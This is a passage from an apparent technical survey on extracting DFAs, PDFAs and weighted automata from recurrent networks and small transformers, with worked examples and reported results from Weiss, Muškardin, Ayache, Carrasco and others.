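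Kolen's argument about diverging vectors is harder to answer. Wang and colleagues respond that extraction from second-order networks was very insensitive to the initial hidden state. This is reassuring about networks trained on regular languages, but Kolen's argument applies to any two vectors in the same cell, wherever the run began. Evidence that the network pulls nearby vectors together would answer it. The one-coordinate network above does this, because the distance between any two of its states at least halves each time the network reads the same symbol from both. Kolen's network pushes nearby vectors apart, but he chose its weights by hand, so it does not show how often training produces such behaviour.

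Other researchers changed the network or the kind of machine they extracted. Das and Mozer built clustering into training, on the assumption that the true state is one of a finite set and that inaccurate weights add noise to it. This encourages discrete states to form, but it doesn't help with a network already trained another way. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, accepted the apparent randomness and extracted a series of increasingly refined machines with probabilistic transitions, including from a chaotic system. Wiles, Blair and Bodén show in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that a network can learn a language no DFA recognises. Any finite set of regions can only approximate such a network's behaviour.

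Kolen also allows that his objection does not apply to extraction when a designer uses the network only to design a finite state machine and then discards the network, because the network's dynamics hardly matter in that case.

### States that merge during training

Merrill and Tsilivis noticed that extraction became easier when they kept training a network after it reached 100% accuracy. For Tomita language 6, the network had 100% accuracy after both two and 20 passes over the data, but they needed far fewer sample words to extract a correct automaton after 20. On languages 1 to 6, merging also tended to leave fewer states as training went on. They suspected that training itself was merging redundant states.

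van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed this process from the start. Their task, streaming parity, was to recognise PARITY. They trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on all sequences of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after each pass. Every input sequence got its own state, except that two sequences shared a state if their hidden vectors lay within a small distance ε.

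At first the automaton had few states and random outputs, because the initial weights were small. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training sequence, so the network was in effect memorising answers. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite, with transitions that led back to existing states. At that moment the error dropped for sequences of every tested length. The network stayed correct on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any it had trained on.

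The finite automaton alone does not prove that the network is correct on sequences of every length. Identical vectors evolve identically when given the same inputs, but vectors less than ε apart may still diverge in the way Kolen described, so the tests on long sequences are still necessary evidence.

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two sequences need the same answers after every continuation, and the network already answers correctly for one of them. Moving the other's hidden vector towards the first then reduces the error, since nearby vectors give similar outputs. In a simplified model of two nearby vectors, they find that a pair merges only if its required outputs agree after every continuation in the training data and

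C < N · G^(n−m)

Here N is the number of continuations in the data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences. G, which is below 1, measures how strongly the initial weights shrink distances between vectors, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Merging therefore needs enough data and small initial weights, and longer sequences merge first. In the experiment, both sequences in each of the 103,460 merged pairs led to the same future outputs.

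Many pairs that could have merged never did, so the final automaton had far more than two states. Minimisation reduced it to the two-state DFA for PARITY. This fits the surplus clusters that Muškardin and colleagues found. Van Rossem and Saxe saw similar behaviour with tanh and on tasks defined by random automata. They found no clear merging in the hidden vectors of a transformer, a network that compares all positions of a sequence with one another instead of updating a single hidden state.

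They also varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, and found a sharp boundary between settings where the network learned parity and settings where it only fitted its training sequences. Networks that learned parity made no errors on sequences of 100 symbols. The others did no better than chance on those sequences, and their automata remained trees. Grouping their hidden states with coarse cells or a small k would still produce a compact automaton, even though the networks had not learned one.

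## Combining queries with a refined partition of the hidden states

A partition fixed in advance cannot be refined where it is too coarse, and random sampling rarely finds the errors of an automaton that fails only on deeply nested brackets. The algorithm that Weiss and colleagues published in 2018, and extended in 2022, addresses both problems. It uses L* to build a candidate DFA from the network's answers, and searches for counterexamples with a partition of the hidden states instead of random sampling. The partition starts as a single cell, and the algorithm splits a cell only after finding, from the network's answers, that it contains vectors from which the network classifies the same continuation differently.

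### Following words through the DFA and the cells

To test a proposed DFA, the algorithm runs Omlin and Giles's breadth-first search over the current cells and follows the same words in the DFA. When it first enters a cell, it pairs the cell with the DFA state that the word leads to. L* always proposes a DFA without redundant states, so if the DFA and the partition are both correct, every cell corresponds to exactly one DFA state. Several cells may correspond to the same state, because the partition can separate vectors that behave alike.

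The search can run into two kinds of conflict:

- In a classification conflict, the network and the DFA give different answers for the word that the search has just followed. That word is a counterexample, and L* uses it to build a new DFA.
- In a partitioning conflict, two words w1 and w2 lead to the same cell but to different DFA states.

A partitioning conflict, in which words w1 and w2 reach the same cell but different DFA states, means that the DFA or the partition is wrong. The two states are not equivalent, so a short search through pairs of DFA states finds a suffix s that is accepted from one and rejected from the other. The DFA therefore classifies w1s and w2s differently, although words that share a cell should be classified the same way after any suffix. The algorithm runs the network on w1s and w2s. If the network contradicts the DFA on either word, that word is a counterexample.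 If it agrees on both, the cell is too coarse because it contains two hidden vectors that lead to different classifications after s. The algorithm tries s on every earlier word that reached the cell, and splits the cell only if none of them gives a counterexample.

The split is made by a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that puts the boundary between two groups of points as far as possible from both. Weiss and colleagues use a version that allows curved boundaries, so a new cell can enclose a vector together with its neighbours. Each split adds one cell, however many coordinates the network has. An SVM sometimes fails to separate the new vector from all the earlier ones in its cell, but later conflicts can trigger further splits. In *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud say that training these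 classifiers may take a lot of computation, and they divide the space with hyperplanes instead.

After a split, the search starts again. It ends when it has followed every symbol from every reachable cell without finding a conflict, and the algorithm then returns the DFA. The algorithm uses only counterexamples it has confirmed against the network, so the DFA never has more states than the network's language requires, though it may have too few.

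### One conflict of each kind

Take a linear network with one coordinate, inputs 0 and 1, and the rule

h_t = 0.5 h_(t-1) + 0.5 x_t

with h_0 = 0, and let it accept when h_t is at least 0.75. If the last symbol is a 1, it contributes 0.5 to h_t. A 1 just before it contributes 0.25, and all earlier symbols together contribute less than 0.25. The network therefore accepts exactly the words that end in 11. To keep the trace short, suppose that the partition already has two cells, divided at 0.3.

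L* first queries the network on the empty word, 0 and 1. The network rejects all three, so the first hypothesis is a single-state DFA that rejects everything. The search begins at hidden state 0, in the lower cell. Reading a 1 leads to 0.5, in the upper cell, and reading another 1 leads to 0.75, where the network accepts but the DFA rejects. This is a classification conflict, and L* receives the counterexample 11.

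L* now proposes the correct DFA. Its states are "none" for words that do not end in 1, "one" for words that end in a single 1, and "two" for words that end in 11. The search pairs the lower cell with "none" and, after the word 1, the upper cell with "one". The word 11 also leads to the upper cell, but to the state "two", which is a partitioning conflict. The empty word is a separating suffix, because "two" accepts and "one" rejects. Like the DFA, the network rejects 1 and accepts 11, so the DFA is right and the upper cell is too coarse. If every split falls halfway between the nearest vectors on either side, the new boundary is at 0.625.

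Resolving the next conflict takes a longer suffix. The word 110 leads to the hidden state 0.375, which is in the same cell as 0.5, the hidden state after 1. But the DFA is in "none" after 110 and in "one" after 1. Both DFA states reject, but the suffix 1 separates them, since the DFA accepts 11 and rejects 1101. The network also accepts 11 and rejects 1101, with hidden states of 0.75 and 0.6875, so the algorithm splits the cell at about 0.44. If the network had accepted 1101, that word would have been a counterexample to the DFA, and the algorithm would not have split the cell.

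One more split, at about 0.72, separates 1101 from 11. The search then finishes without a conflict, and the algorithm returns the three-state DFA. The final partition has five cells.

### Stopping too early

If this partition had started as a single cell, as it does in the real algorithm, the search would have covered only the empty word, 0 and 1. It would have found no conflict and accepted the DFA that rejects every word.

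Weiss and colleagues use two safeguards against this. Before accepting a DFA, the algorithm compares it with the network on extra words, either 100 short random ones or one accepted and one rejected word that the user supplies. The first split is also much more aggressive than the later ones, cutting the space along the ten coordinates in which the conflicting vectors differ most to give up to 1,024 cells.

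The method depends heavily on these safeguards. When Weiss and colleagues removed them, most runs accepted the first DFA that L* proposed, which usually had about two states. On words of 1,000 symbols, average fidelity ranged from 55% to 74% across the groups of networks. With the safeguards in place, 36 of 54 runs in their 2018 experiments ended with exactly the language that the network had been trained on, but one run on an LSTM still accepted a two-state DFA that matched the network poorly.

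### Results on small random languages

For the main experiment, Weiss and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with five or ten states and alphabets of three or five symbols. They trained six two-layer networks on each DFA, three LSTMs and three GRUs, with hidden sizes of 50, 100 and 500. Each extraction had a 30-second limit. Most of the 180 runs finished sooner, and the rest returned the last DFA that L* had constructed.

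They ran two older methods on the same networks. Quantisation cut every coordinate in two and had 500 seconds per network. K-means had no time limit, tried seven values of k from 1 to 31, and kept the DFA that agreed best with the network on test words. The results for hidden size 100, with fidelity and coverage measured on words of 1,000 symbols, were:

| Network | Target DFA | Refined partition: states | Refined partition: fidelity | Quantisation: states | Quantisation: coverage | K-means: fidelity |
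|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5 states, 3 symbols | 5.0 | 100% | 40,088 | 100% | 81% |
| LSTM | 5 states, 5 symbols | 6.6 | 100% | 47,873 | 79% | 82% |
| LSTM | 10 states, 3 symbols | 23.4 | 99% | 83,402 | 2% | 74% |
| GRU | 5 states, 3 symbols | 5.0 | 100% | 49,203 | 100% | 100% |
| GRU | 5 states, 5 symbols | 5.0 | 100% | 60,089 | 41% | 100% |
| GRU | 10 states, 3 symbols | 23.3 | 100% | 103,488 | 6% | 94% |

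Coverage is the share of words for which the automaton has all the transitions it needs. Quantisation often ran out of time before exploring all its cells, so many of its automata were incomplete. With hidden size 500 and ten-state targets, they covered none of the words of 50 symbols or more. Their fidelity on the words they did cover was often above 99%, but this may mean little, because there were so many cells that nearly every vector the search visited could have had its own.

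K-means worked about as well as the new method on GRUs with five-state targets, but much worse on most LSTMs. Weiss and colleagues don't explain why. GRUs also gave the purest clusters in the study of 1,350 networks described above, so their hidden states may be easier to group.

The new method did worst on networks with hidden size 50 and ten-state targets. These networks had learned their languages imperfectly, with average test accuracies of 91% for LSTMs and 94% for GRUs. The extracted DFAs averaged 68 states for LSTMs and 76 for GRUs, and their fidelity on long words was 88% and 92%, respectively.

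### Words that a nearly perfect network gets wrong

On easy languages, random sampling does almost as well as the refined partition. It recovered all seven Tomita languages from their networks, taking about ten seconds for each, compared with less than one second for the refined partition. Balanced brackets are much harder for random sampling.

Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on words made of brackets and the letters a to z. The training set had about 44,600 words, with brackets nested up to eleven deep. Both networks classified all of them correctly, and at least 99.9% of a separate test set. L* then had 400 seconds per network, once with the refined partition and once with random words as the source of counterexamples:

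| Network | Source of counterexamples | Greatest depth handled correctly | Fidelity on the training words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | refined partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random words | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | refined partition | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random words | 3 | 94.19% |

The partition produced short counterexamples such as (()) and ((())), and L* learned one more level of nesting from each. None took longer than 14 seconds to find. Random sampling took almost four minutes to find its third counterexample on the LSTM, a 24-symbol word made up mostly of letters.

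The ninth counterexample from the GRU was a word with unbalanced brackets that the network accepted. The network had learned accidental patterns in its most deeply nested training words. L* included the mistake in its next DFA, which no longer described balanced brackets up to any nesting depth.

An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words correctly. But within seconds, the extraction found that the network also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such word in 400 seconds. However, the extraction failed to describe the network accurately. Its last DFA had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training words.

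Weiss and colleagues also extracted DFAs from networks trained to predict the next symbol. To make such a network accept or reject words, they chose a threshold and rejected any word in which the network gave some symbol, or the end of the word, a probability below that threshold. One network was trained only on correct words with three types of brackets. The first 24 DFAs extracted from it looked like increasingly good approximations of the bracket language, and the 24th had 26 states. The next had 47 states, because L* had begun to record the network's mistakes. For instance, the network accepted a word that closes a square bracket before the round bracket inside it.

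The same network shows why short counterexamples matter. When Weiss and colleagues drew test words from the network's own predictions, the first counterexample came in under a second but had 57 symbols. L* spent the rest of the 400 seconds processing it and never proposed another DFA. With the refined partition, L* had reached its 24th DFA after 128 seconds.

### Networks that learned their language badly

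The method slows down sharply when no small DFA matches the network's behaviour. Weiss and colleagues trained 40 networks on random DFAs with ten states and ten symbols, and the networks reached average test accuracies of only 74% to 79%. None of the extractions finished. With a time limit of 50 seconds, the extracted DFAs had an average of 113 to 141 states. Raising the limit to 1,000 seconds increased the average to between 728 and 830 states, but the DFAs' fidelity on words of 1,000 symbols rose by only three to five percentage points, to between 81% and 90%.

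Work on L*'s table took almost all the time. The average equivalence query, which searches through the cells, took less than 1.5 seconds. In every 1,000-second run, L* spent at least 314 seconds turning one counterexample into a new DFA. Weiss and colleagues suggest that a more efficient learning algorithm, such as TTT, would help.

When time runs out, the user can take either L*'s last DFA or the automaton that the search built from the cells. On these networks, the automaton built from the cells had a fidelity of only 61% to 70%, well below that of L*'s DFA. Weiss and colleagues attribute the difference to L*'s suffixes, which test what happens several symbols ahead, whereas the search uses only a vector's classification and its next transitions.

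### What agreement with the partition proves

The 2018 paper describes its method as exact learning combined with abstraction, while the abstract of the journal version by Weiss and colleagues uses the term "abstract interpretation". However, the cells are not a sound abstraction, because the search takes each cell's transitions from a single vector.

The five-cell partition from the worked example has this defect. The top cell contains all values above about 0.72, and the search first enters it at 0.75. From there, reading a 0 leads to 0.375, in the cell between 0.3 and 0.44, and the search records that transition. The word 1111 also ends in the top cell, at 0.9375, but reading a 0 from there leads to about 0.469, in the next cell up. A sound abstraction would need to include both transitions or use a finer partition. The DFA in this example is correct, but the search did not prove it.

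Agreement between the DFA and the cells therefore does not prove that the DFA is equivalent to the network, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge. Any disagreement the algorithm reports does show that the two differ, because the algorithm runs the network on the word in question.

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) gives a clear case of a wrong acceptance. It applied the algorithm to small transformers, using the vector just before the output layer as the hidden state. The transformers were trained on words of 32 symbols to predict the state of a target automaton after each symbol. On six of the seven languages, the algorithm recovered the target automaton in 17 of 18 runs, usually in about 0.2 seconds.

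One of these languages describes moves left and right along a row of three squares. All three extractions for this language produced the exact target automaton, but the transformers agreed with it only 95% of the time on the last ten symbols of 100-symbol words. The search had ended before it reached words long enough to reveal the difference. On PARITY, which the transformers did not learn beyond the training length, the extracted automata matched the transformers' predictions at these positions only about half the time.

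### Conformance testing

Conformance testing checks a program against a finite-state model, using the model to choose the tests. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, 2022) uses it to answer L*'s equivalence queries. In the paper's main method, each test word starts with a path to a known state of the proposed DFA, continues with random symbols, and ends with a suffix that distinguishes states of the DFA. The method requires no access to the hidden states. Unlike plain random sampling, it tests from every known state, including those that random words seldom reach.

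Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, compares the three approaches on networks that had learned the Tomita languages with 100% training and validation accuracy. Each run had 500 seconds. The final DFAs had the following numbers of states:

| Tomita language | Refined partition | Random sampling | Conformance testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
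| 2 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

For languages 1 to 4, the refined partition gave DFAs as small as the smallest DFA for the language. For language 7, it stopped at two states, although the language needs five. Conformance testing found words that six of the seven networks misclassified, despite their perfect measured accuracy. It found none for language 4, but it found some even for language 1, which consists simply of words without a 0.

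Muškardin also tried to refute DFAs that the other methods had accepted. On a network trained on balanced brackets, the refined partition stopped after two counterexamples. Conformance testing then found six more, each in less than five seconds. Weiss and colleagues got a much stronger result with the refined partition, reaching a nesting depth of eight, but the networks and their training data were different.

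Random sampling also stopped after two counterexamples on this language, even with a tolerance of 0.1%. Conformance testing found more after an average of 166 test words. Only brackets change the DFA's state in this language, so a variant that mostly picks state-changing symbols needed at most 14 test words. That variant uses knowledge of the language that would not be available for an unfamiliar network.

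Muškardin treats a larger DFA as more accurate because L* adds states only in response to the network's answers. A counterexample proves that the smaller DFA differs from the network, but the number of states is little indication of how often they differ. In a separate run on Tomita language 3, random sampling needed 33,929 words to refute the correct five-state DFA for the language, while conformance testing needed 1,428. The network therefore seems to misclassify very few random words. Someone looking for the network's errors needs the conformance tests, but the five-state DFA is probably a better summary of its usual behaviour and is small enough for a person to read.

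Results from a 2023 competition on extracting simple models from neural networks, which Muškardin's team won, suggest the same. For one network, an 18-state DFA had an error rate of 0.0002% on the organisers' hidden test words, but stronger testing found many counterexamples, which made the DFA much larger. For another network, increasing the DFA from 200 to 7,708 states reduced the error rate only from 0.12% to 0.075%.

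## Weighted automata and grammars for networks that output probabilities

A DFA can only accept or reject a string, but many recurrent networks output probabilities. A classifier may give the probability that a comment is abusive, and a language model gives a probability for each possible next symbol and for the end of the sequence. Applying a threshold turns such a network into a yes/no classifier that L* can handle, but discards the probabilities. Weighted automata can represent them because they assign a number to each string.

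### Automata that compute numbers

A weighted automaton with n states has a row vector α of n initial weights, an n × n matrix M_a for each symbol a, and a column vector β of n final weights. Its output for the word a_1 a_2 … a_k is

f(a_1 a_2 … a_k) = α M_(a_1) M_(a_2) … M_(a_k) β

The row vector changes with every symbol, like a hidden state, so a weighted automaton is a recurrent network with a linear update and a separate matrix for each symbol. A DFA is the special case in which the row vector always has a single 1, marking the current state, and β has a 1 for each accepting state.

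Spreading weight over several states makes the automaton more powerful. Suppose α = (1, 0), M_0 leaves the row vector unchanged, M_1 adds the first weight to the second, and the output is the second weight. After a word with k ones, the vector is (1, k), so two states are enough to count the ones in a word of any length. A machine that is in one state at a time and has one output per state would need infinitely many states to do this.

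A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) moves between states exactly as a DFA does, but each state also holds a probability for every next symbol and for stopping. If a PDFA has a single state that emits the symbol "a" with probability 0.6 and stops with probability 0.4, the word "aa" has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. PDFAs can represent fewer functions than weighted automata but are easier to read.

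### Reading an automaton off a Hankel matrix

The Hankel matrix of a function f on words has a row for every prefix u, a column for every suffix v, and the entry H(u, v) = f(uv). It is an infinite version of L*'s observation table, with numbers instead of yes/no entries. The rank of the Hankel matrix, the number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton for f. If the rank is infinite, no weighted automaton computes f.

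Half of this theorem follows from the formula above. In an automaton with n states, H(u, v) is the product of the row vector reached after reading u and a column vector that depends only on v. H is then the product of a matrix with n columns and a matrix with n rows, so its rank is at most n. The Myhill-Nerode theorem uses the number of distinct rows instead of the rank. When f counts 1s, H has infinitely many distinct rows, but they are all linear combinations of two of them.

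Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, use the other half of the theorem, which constructs the automaton from the matrix. Their method, spectral extraction, needs only the network's outputs:

1. Choose finite sets of prefixes and suffixes, and run the network on every combination to fill a block H. For each symbol a, fill a second block H_a with the values f(uav).
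2. Compute the singular value decomposition H = U D Vᵀ. The columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and D is a diagonal matrix of singular values, largest first. Keep the r largest values, and set P = U D and S = Vᵀ.
3. Multiply the row of H for the empty prefix by S⁺ to get α, and P⁺ by the column for the empty suffix to get β. The matrix for symbol a is M_a = P⁺ H_a S⁺. The sign ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that have none.

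The automaton reproduces f exactly if the block has the same rank as the whole matrix, r equals that rank, and the prefixes include all their own prefixes.

Suppose a network outputs 0.9 after an odd number of 1s and 0.1 after an even number. With the empty word and 1 as both prefixes and suffixes, the blocks are:

| Prefix | H, empty suffix | H, suffix 1 | H_1, empty suffix | H_1, suffix 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
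| empty | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Reading a 0 does not change the output, so H_0 equals H. The singular values are 1 and 0.8, and the formulas give α = (0.707, 0.566) and β = (0.707, −0.707). M_0 leaves the row vector unchanged, and M_1 flips the sign of its second entry. The first state therefore always contributes 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5 to the output. The second contributes −0.4 after an even number of 1s and +0.4 after an odd number, so the totals are 0.1 and 0.9 respectively.

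The automaton is correct. One of its states holds the average output and the other holds the deviation from that average, so the states do not correspond to "even" and "odd". Keeping only the larger singular value would leave a one-state automaton that outputs 0.5 for every word.

Ayache and colleagues tested the method on GRUs trained on 48 synthetic competition problems, with alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols, and on two real datasets. They compared each automaton with its network by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a set of words. The two were very close on all but two of the synthetic problems.

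The automata do less well on a second measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It takes the automaton's most likely next symbols, here five, and adds up the probabilities that the network gives them, with less weight for lower-ranked symbols. It then divides by the best possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 1. For 47 of the problems, Ayache and colleagues list the best score on the competition's test words. It is above 0.9 for 28 problems and below 0.8 for 12, and the lowest is 0.44. On problem 34, the automaton's perplexity was within 0.2% of the network's, but its NDCG was only 0.57.

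On the same problem, the automaton gave 41% of the test words a negative "probability", which can happen because spectral extraction does not force the outputs to be probabilities. Ayache and colleagues replaced the negative values with 10⁻³⁰ and argue that they occur on words to which the network assigns extremely low probability. This is plausible, but their perplexity formula weights each word by its probability, so errors on unlikely words barely affect it. They also concede that larger weighted automata are hard to read.

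Large blocks take a lot of computation to process. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) shows that the Hankel matrix of a weighted automaton has a structure that lets it be stored in a compressed format, the tensor train. The paper's version of the algorithm is exponentially faster in the size of the matrix if the blocks are given in this format.

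### Finding counterexamples by regression

Unlike spectral extraction, L* checks its automaton against the network on new words. Balle and Mohri extended L* to weighted automata. In their version, the table contains numbers and is closed when every lower row is a linear combination of upper rows. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) then applied this algorithm to networks and used the hidden states to look for counterexamples.

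The refined partition in the previous section assigns each hidden state to a DFA state. A weighted automaton has a vector of weights instead of a current state, so Okudono and colleagues fit a regression that predicts this vector from the network's hidden state. A word is a counterexample if the network's and the automaton's outputs for it differ by at least 0.05. The search for counterexamples gives priority to extending words whose predicted vectors are far from those of words already tested. It stops extending a word once more than M tested words have similar vectors.

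No algorithm can decide in general whether a weighted automaton and a network agree, and this search may never end. Okudono and colleagues therefore accept the automaton once the most promising candidate is longer than 20 symbols.

Okudono and colleagues trained LSTMs to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states and outputs between 0 and 1. With M = 5, the extracted automata had a mean squared error of 0.00044 against the networks, a typical error of about 0.02. A plain search that tried the shortest words first did equally well in about the same time, with an error of 0.00042. The regression helped when the training data contained only words in which each symbol forms a single block, such as aabccc. In that case, the regression with M = 2 gave the most accurate automata of all the methods. They suggest that words outside the training pattern make poor counterexamples, because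 the network's behaviour on them is arbitrary. Avoiding such words is sensible for someone who wants a compact copy of the network, but someone looking for its faults would want to test them.

The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks, even though only the networks used a graphics processor. For a network that scored balanced brackets by their nesting depth, the automata handled one level of nesting with M = 5 and two levels with M = 15.

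### Next-symbol probabilities within a tolerance

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) adapted L* to extract PDFAs from language models. In their table, the entry for prefix u and suffix v is the probability of the last symbol of v, given u and the rest of v. They did not use the probabilities of whole words because these become too small to compare. For example, a word of 100 symbols, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

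A trained network may never produce exactly the same probabilities twice, so requiring rows to match exactly would create a new state for almost every prefix. Weiss and colleagues treat two rows as equal if their corresponding entries differ by at most a tolerance t, usually 0.1. Even if the algorithm stops before the table is closed, the PDFA's next-symbol probabilities are within t of the network's after every prefix in the table.

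They extracted PDFAs from LSTMs trained on ten languages from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol, and on three small languages in which the next symbol can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back. They compared them with spectral extraction and with n-grams, which predict the next symbol from the last few symbols alone. The word error rate is the share of positions at which the surrogate and the network disagree about the most likely next symbol:

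| Training language | PDFA: states | PDFA: error | Spectral: error | N-grams: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 1, synthetic | 152 | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| SPiCe 2, synthetic | 962 | 8.0% | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 3, synthetic | 675 | 32.7% | 46.6% | 46.0% |
| SPiCe 4, letters of English verbs | 4,999 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 14 | 4,999 | 44.2% | 53.1% | 7.9% |
| Cycle of nine states | 9 | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |

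The PDFA for the nine-state cycle had exactly the right structure, while n-grams failed because the last few symbols do not determine the position in the cycle. On six of the ten SPiCe languages, however, n-grams were far better than either kind of automaton. They had the advantage of five million sample words, while the PDFA's table could hold at most 5,000 prefixes. On seven SPiCe languages the PDFA had between 4,987 and 5,000 states, so almost every prefix in the table had its own state and the automaton was little more than a list of prefixes.

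The tolerance t also has a large effect. For SPiCe 1, t = 0.1 produced a single-state PDFA with an error of 37.6%. Lowering t to 0.05 gave the 152-state automaton in the table. Weiss and colleagues recommend starting with a large tolerance and lowering it if the algorithm accepts an automaton too quickly.

### Why a tolerance does not define states

L* makes one state for each group of equal rows. This works because equality is transitive, so if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. But this rule can fail when equality means being within a tolerance t. With t = 0.15, the probability 0.5 equals both 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.4 and 0.6 do not equal each other. The learner can group 0.5 with either of them or keep all three apart.

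Weiss and colleagues handle this by clustering prefixes. They form rough groups and split them until each symbol leads from each group to only one group. They then split the groups until every pair within a group is equal within t, and repeat the first kind of split if necessary. The result satisfies both conditions but is not unique. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) gives an example with the three probabilities above in which one grouping produces a PDFA with three states and another produces one with two.

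An algorithm by Mayr, Yovine and colleagues avoids the choice by replacing the tolerance with a transitive relation. In the simplest version, quantisation, the user divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals. Two next-symbol distributions are equivalent if, for every symbol, the two probabilities they assign fall in the same interval. Other versions require the distributions to have the same r most likely symbols, and some also require those symbols to be in the same order.

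Two prefixes then belong to the same class if their distributions are equivalent after every continuation. This is the Myhill-Nerode test with distributions in place of yes-or-no answers. The relation is a congruence, meaning that equivalent prefixes remain equivalent when the same symbol is appended to both. Carrasco and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many classes and the teacher answers equivalence queries correctly, the adapted L* halts with a PDFA that has as few states as possible. With κ = 7, two equivalent probabilities differ by at most 1/7, or about 0.143, so the PDFA also meets a tolerance of 0.15.

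Quantisation has the drawback of arbitrary boundaries between intervals. With κ = 3, it treats the probabilities 0.33 and 0.34 as different but 0.34 and 0.66 as the same. Weiss and colleagues had considered quantisation and rejected it because it may be too strict at these boundaries.

Carrasco and colleagues also describe a language model that cannot be learned by merging only prefixes that stay within the tolerance. The model's only letter is a, and it assigns probability 0.4 to another a after 1, 3, 6, 10, … letters, with ever larger gaps, and 0.6 after any other number. A one-state PDFA that always gives 0.5 is within 0.15 of this model everywhere. But the learner may not merge the prefixes of lengths 1 and 3, because two letters later the model gives 0.4 for one and 0.6 for the other. Every other pair of lengths in the series conflicts in the same way, so no finite grouping exists.

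Quantisation with κ = 3 succeeds on this model and produces a single state, because 0.4 and 0.6 both lie in the middle interval. With κ = 2, the boundary at 0.5 separates them, and the number of classes is infinite. A coarser division can therefore make the automaton larger, which is a reason to try several values of κ.

### News titles and comments

Natural language adds the problem of a large vocabulary. In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extracted weighted automata from two LSTMs. One LSTM sorted news titles into seven topics with 81% accuracy, and the other recognised toxic Wikipedia comments with 90% accuracy. They recorded each network's output probabilities after every word and used k-means to group them into 40 states for the titles and 20 for the comments. For each word, they counted how often it led from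 one state to another and turned the counts into a matrix of transition probabilities.

Most rows of these matrices were empty. The titles contain about 206,000 words in total but 20,317 different ones, and Wei and colleagues estimate that half of these occur no more than about twice. A word that occurs twice can fill at most two of its 40 rows. They compared several ways to fill the rest, measured by how often the automaton and the network chose the same label:

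| Method | News titles | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fill empty rows with zeros | 26% | 57% |
| Give all next states equal probability | 60% | 86% |
| Copy from similar states, or stay in the current state | 80% | 91% |
| Also add a fixed probability of staying at every word | 82% | 92% |
| Also run the network on altered sentences | 84% | 94% |

The fixed probability of staying helps the automaton retain the effect of earlier words. It improved agreement on labels but made the output probabilities less similar to the network's. Wei and colleagues made the altered sentences by replacing some words with near-synonyms and others with a marker for an unknown word.

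Even the best automaton disagreed with the network on about one news title in six. Many of its transitions are based on assumptions about how similar states behave rather than on observations of the network. Because the states are groups of outputs, two partly read titles with the same topic probabilities share a state even if the network would respond differently to the next word.

### Language models under constraints

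Restricting the vocabulary makes extraction from a language model more manageable. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-2 in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*. Their algorithm works on GPT-2, a transformer rather than a recurrent network, because it needs only next-symbol probabilities. A guide automaton determines which symbols may come next, and a sampling rule may keep only the most likely ones. The learner builds a PDFA of the combined system.

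Constraints give many continuations a probability of zero, and the model's behaviour after these continuations is irrelevant. The learner therefore compares two prefixes only on continuations that are possible after both, and requires equivalent distributions to allow the same symbols. This saves queries and can merge states that the ordinary congruence keeps separate. On random PDFAs of about 1,000 states, the new algorithm, Omit-Zero, was about 24 times faster than the standard one and three times faster than a version whose teacher simply recognised impossible words.

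One case study looked for gender bias in how GPT-2 completes "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in". The guide allowed ten fields, and the sampling rule kept the two most likely. The results depended on whether the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the model's symbols, put a space before each word:

| Sentence | With a space | Without a space |
|---|---|---|
| The man | medicine 57%, engineering 43% | art 72%, math 28% |
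| The woman | medicine 65%, business 35% | art 80%, engineering 20% |

Without the space, the tokenizer splits "medicine" into three pieces, so its probability is the product of three probabilities. The tokenizer setting changed the answers more than the choice between "man" and "woman" did. Keeping only the top two fields can also exaggerate differences, because a field that drops from second to third place disappears from the PDFA.

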